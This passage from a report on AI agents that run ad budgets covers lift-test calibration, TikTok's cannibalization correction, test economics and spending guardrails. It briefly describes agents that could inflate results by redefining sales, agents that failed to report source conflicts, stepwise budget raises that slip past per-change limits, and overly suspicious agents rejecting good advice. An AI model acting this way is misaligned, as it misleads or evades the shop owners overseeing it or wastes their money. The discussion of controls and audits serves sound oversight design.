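The agent's own choices can cause the same problem. Multiplying every campaign's ROAS by 0.4 doesn't change their order, so an agent that always funds the top-ranked campaign still tends to choose campaigns with the largest errors. It needs separate corrections for search, remarketing and ads to new customers. It should also increase the standard deviation as its tests get older, so that a new experiment gets more weight.

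### TikTok's cannibalization correction

TikTok uses calibration on the ads it buys to attract new users. Its system corrects for cannibalization, which happens when paid ads get credit for people who would have joined anyway. Li and colleagues define the cannibalization rate as

1 − (new users the ads caused / new users credited to the ads)

If TikTok's attribution system credits the ads with 1,000 new users and an experiment shows that they caused 300, the rate is 70 percent.

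Experiments are too infrequent to guide daily budgets, so TikTok built a correction layer that extends their results to other days:

1. Analysts remove experiments with too little advertising or interference from other tests. They also adjust for people whom the ads only caused to join sooner.
2. A fairly simple statistical model learns to predict the number of new users that each channel causes per day. Its inputs include the calendar, the amount of advertising and signs of how many people would be joining without ads.
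3. The system compares this prediction with the credited number to estimate the day's cannibalization rate.
4. A second model divides the correction among individual campaigns.

For example, suppose two campaigns in a channel have 600 and 400 credited users, and the system estimates that 700 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway. If the second model scores the first campaign as three times as prone to cannibalization, it subtracts 525 users from that campaign and 175 from the other. The corrected figures, 75 and 225, add up to the total that the experiments support, but no experiment tested either campaign. Li and colleagues caution that these campaign figures are allocations, not measurements of what each campaign caused.

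Li and colleagues calibrated the system on earlier experiments and compared its predictions with the results of later ones. It reduced the error in the uncorrected figures by 91 percent, compared with 69 percent for a machine-learning model that identified likely organic users one device at a time.

TikTok's teams then used the corrected figures to change their budgets and traffic strategy, and the cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues withhold the starting rate. If it fell from 70 to 55 percent, for example, the ads would have caused 450 of every 1,000 credited sign-ups, up from 300.

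This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the correction caused the fall. No group of markets kept using the old figures, so a change in season, competition or ad products could also explain it. Li and colleagues call the fall "consistent with" the system helping, and don't specify whether they measured it with new experiments or with the model's own estimates. If they used the model's estimates, the teams may have moved some of the money toward campaigns whose effects the model overestimated.

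A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean more growth. Suppose TikTok reduced its advertising, and the number of users credited to the ads fell from 1,000 to 400 while the number who joined because of them fell from 300 to 180. The rate would drop from 70 to 55 percent, even though the ads brought in fewer people. A better test of the system would be to give the corrected figures to randomly chosen markets and compare their new users per dollar with those of the other markets.

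### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth running if it is likely to prevent a budget mistake that costs more than the test. For example, before its new lift test, the shop's estimate was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. It plans to spend $100,000 on the campaign next year but could stop the campaign instead. For simplicity, this example assumes that the return doesn't depend on how much the shop spends.

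Without a test, the expected profit is zero either way, because 2.0 is the break-even point. With a test as precise as the one above, the combined estimate has an even chance of being above 2.0, and it averages about 2.7 when it is. At that return, the shop makes about $35,700 on its $100,000. If the estimate is below 2.0, the shop stops and loses nothing. The test therefore adds about $17,800 to expected profit.

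The price of the holdout is the profit that the withheld ads would have earned, plus staff time and fees. Suppose the test withholds $5,000 worth of ads:

| | Estimate near break-even | Estimate far above break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ROAS before the test | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected gain from a better decision | $17,800 | $200 |
| Expected profit lost in the holdout | $0 | $5,000 |

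The shop should test the first campaign unless the work costs more than $17,800. It shouldn't test the second, because the result would change its decision only about 1 percent of the time. A smaller budget also reduces the gain from testing. A shop that planned to spend only $5,000 on the first campaign would gain about $900.

A second lift test like the first would be worth less than $20 to the shop, because the estimate of 1.2 is already well below break-even. An agent should therefore test campaigns with large budgets and uncertain returns that are estimated to be near break-even. Google similarly recommends testing before major budget decisions, and finds that most advertisers run only one or two lift studies a year.

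*Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, by Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, presents evidence that large advertisers on Facebook benefit from experimenting. However, the researchers worked for Facebook and didn't choose at random which firms experimented, and better-run firms may both experiment more and advertise better.

### Instructions for an agent

These results suggest four instructions:

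1. Record who produced each figure, what that party gains from it, which definition and dates it covers, and which experiment last checked it.
2. Aim for profit in the principal's own sales records, after subtracting the cost of the ads. Do not aim for ROAS.
3. Limit any budget change that relies on an untested figure, and get approval for larger ones.
4. Report disagreements between sources, even after deciding which source to believe.

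For the boot shop, the agent might record: "Meta, paid by the shop, reports a ROAS of 5.0 for November, counting purchases within seven days of a click or one day of a view. A lift test Meta ran in October gave 1.0, plus or minus 0.5. The combined estimate is 1.2." If Meta later changes its attribution window, the agent can see that the old correction no longer applies.

Total sales vary too much from day to day to show what one campaign did. They work better as a check on the whole budget, alongside experiments on individual channels. Someone other than the agent should control the sales records, because the agent could otherwise make its results look better by changing what counts as a sale.

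The limit on untested changes has to be cumulative. An agent that can raise a budget by 10 percent a week can multiply it by 2.6 in ten weeks without breaking the rule. The shop could instead allow a total change of up to 20 percent from the last tested budget.

A useful report of a disagreement is specific: "Meta and Google together claimed $9,000 of last week's sales, but the shop sold $6,500." Agents in experiments often didn't report such conflicts, so the shop shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

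### Spending limits, approvals and audit logs

Limits on an agent are more reliable when other software enforces them. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that an instruction to stay within a budget is only a request, while a spending cap in the system that buys the ads is a control. Brinsa suggests testing any approval step by checking whether the campaign can go live before a person approves it. The system should also ask for approval again if someone materially changes the campaign afterward.

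Several such controls exist, but they differ in who keeps the records:

| Control | What it limits or records | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| PubMatic's guardrails | Budgets, approved ads and websites, human approvals, agents' actions | PubMatic |
| Ad Context Protocol | Authorized budget, division among channels, checks before a purchase | The buyer's side keeps the full plan, and the seller supplies delivery figures |
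| Agencies' own tools | How much AI processing their staff and agents use | The agency |

PubMatic (2026) lets a buyer set budget thresholds and a list of approved ads and websites. When a decision exceeds the agent's authority, the agent must wait for a person to approve it with a one-time passcode. The system logs every action and flags behavior that departs from the buyer's settings. These protections are useful against an agent that overspends, but PubMatic is an interested party too, so the buyer should keep its own copy of the log.

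The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard for buying ads through agents, launched by PubMatic and five other companies in October 2025. PPC Land's *PubMatic guardrails block AI agents from unapproved ad inventory* reports that the specification didn't include a check on whether an agent stayed within its buyer's limits. Version 3.0 adds an experimental one. The buyer registers a plan, for example one that authorizes $500,000 and assigns 55 percent of it to online video. The agent's software checks each proposed purchase against the plan, and the seller must make its own check before carrying out the purchase, so an agent that skipped the first check could still fail the second. By default, the seller doesn't see the total budget, so it knows less about how much more it could ask for.

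Even so, part of the record depends on the seller. AdCP's format for delivery reports covers spending, impressions, locations, channels and pace, but has no field for sales. A perfect log would therefore show that the agent spent the money as planned, but not that the ads worked.

Agencies are also building their own tools, mainly to control the cost of running AI. One agency found that a single employee had used 1.5 million tokens, the units of text AI companies bill by, in a day. Another, PMG, sets daily limits for each user and reviews anyone who reaches them (Rijo, 2026, *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them*). Tracking token use wouldn't detect an inflated return on ad spend (ROAS).

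### Is testing too slow?

Testing is too slow for daily decisions, but without it, errors can last for years. A campaign that costs $500 a day and has a true ROAS of 1.2 loses the shop $200 a day. It would lose $9,800 during a seven-week wait for a test and $73,000 in a year without one. James & James compares its platforms' figures with a marketing-mix model only once a quarter. Eric Tilbury of Inuvo concedes that a quarterly check delays feedback but says that a brand without a model might not notice such an error for a year.

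Some tests are quicker. *Comparison Lift* (2020) describes a platform where tests lasted an average of 5.2 days, but these compared ads with each other, which is easier than measuring the ads' effect. For lift studies, which measure that effect, Google recommends at least 14 days because a shorter study can miss up to 17 percent of it when customers take a long time to buy.

An agent can also avoid waiting by automatically giving every new audience its own holdout, as Konitzer proposes. The agent then has recent results when it needs to decide, and it can use a correction like TikTok's between experiments.

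### Can small firms test?

Small firms can run useful tests if they stop requiring statistical significance. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a firm that tries two options on some of its customers, then uses the better one for everyone else. A larger test makes the choice more reliable but exposes more people to the worse option. When the firm has no reason to favor either option in advance, the most profitable number of customers to test on each one is

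*n* = √[(*N*/4)(*s*/*σ*)² + (¾(*s*/*σ*)²)²] − ¾(*s*/*σ*)²

Here *N* is the total number of customers, *s* is the standard deviation of profit per customer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of average profit across the kinds of ads the firm might run.

For a shop with 20,000 customers, where *s* is $5 and *σ* is $0.10, the usual formula requires 39,200 customers per ad to detect a difference of $0.10, almost twice as many as the shop has. Feit and Berman's formula requires about 2,100 per ad. The shop would choose the worse ad about a quarter of the time, but mostly when the two were so similar that the mistake cost little. When testing ads against no ads, a firm that expects the ads to be profitable should make the group that sees no ads the smaller one.

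Google has lowered the minimum budget for its own incrementality tests from about $100,000 to $5,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster*. This is possible partly because Google now supplements the study with historical campaign data, as its *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains. This is a form of the calibration described above, and it can be sensible, but Google, an interested party, chooses the historical data.

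Suppose data from past campaigns suggest a return of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a small test finds a return of zero with a standard error of 2.0. Combining them gives 1.6. An agent that combined this 1.6 with its own estimate from the same campaigns would count those campaigns twice. It should ask for the result of the test alone, if Google provides it. Google says its method relies primarily on data from the test, so past campaigns may count for less than in this example.

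For the smallest budgets, even a cheap test may cost more than it can save. The shop could then set a fixed limit on what it is willing to lose and compare total sales before and after large changes. If it uses marketing-mix models, its agent could follow Chen and Lim's recommendation to report the range of plausible results, because a single estimate would hide the uncertainty. In one of their simulations, four models each explained about 99 percent of the variation in sales, yet their estimates for a channel with a true return of 1.97 ranged from 1.18 to 4.38.

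### Can an agent be too suspicious?

An agent that is too suspicious can cost a shop as much as one that is too trusting. If a campaign has a true ROAS of 3.0, the shop makes 50 cents of profit on every dollar it spends, so an agent that cuts $500 a day from that campaign loses the shop $250 a day. In experiments, a warning about manipulation has also made agents reject good advice.

Calibrating a platform's reported figure, rather than ignoring it, lets an agent respond when the figure changes. If 40 percent of the return Meta reports is incremental and its reported ROAS rises from 5 to 8, the agent's estimate of incremental ROAS rises from 2.0 to 3.2. That may be enough reason to run a test or increase the budget slightly.

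The agent should also test some campaigns with low reported returns. If it tests only those whose returns seem too high, it will find overestimates but never learn that it has cut ads that led to sales the platform couldn't track.
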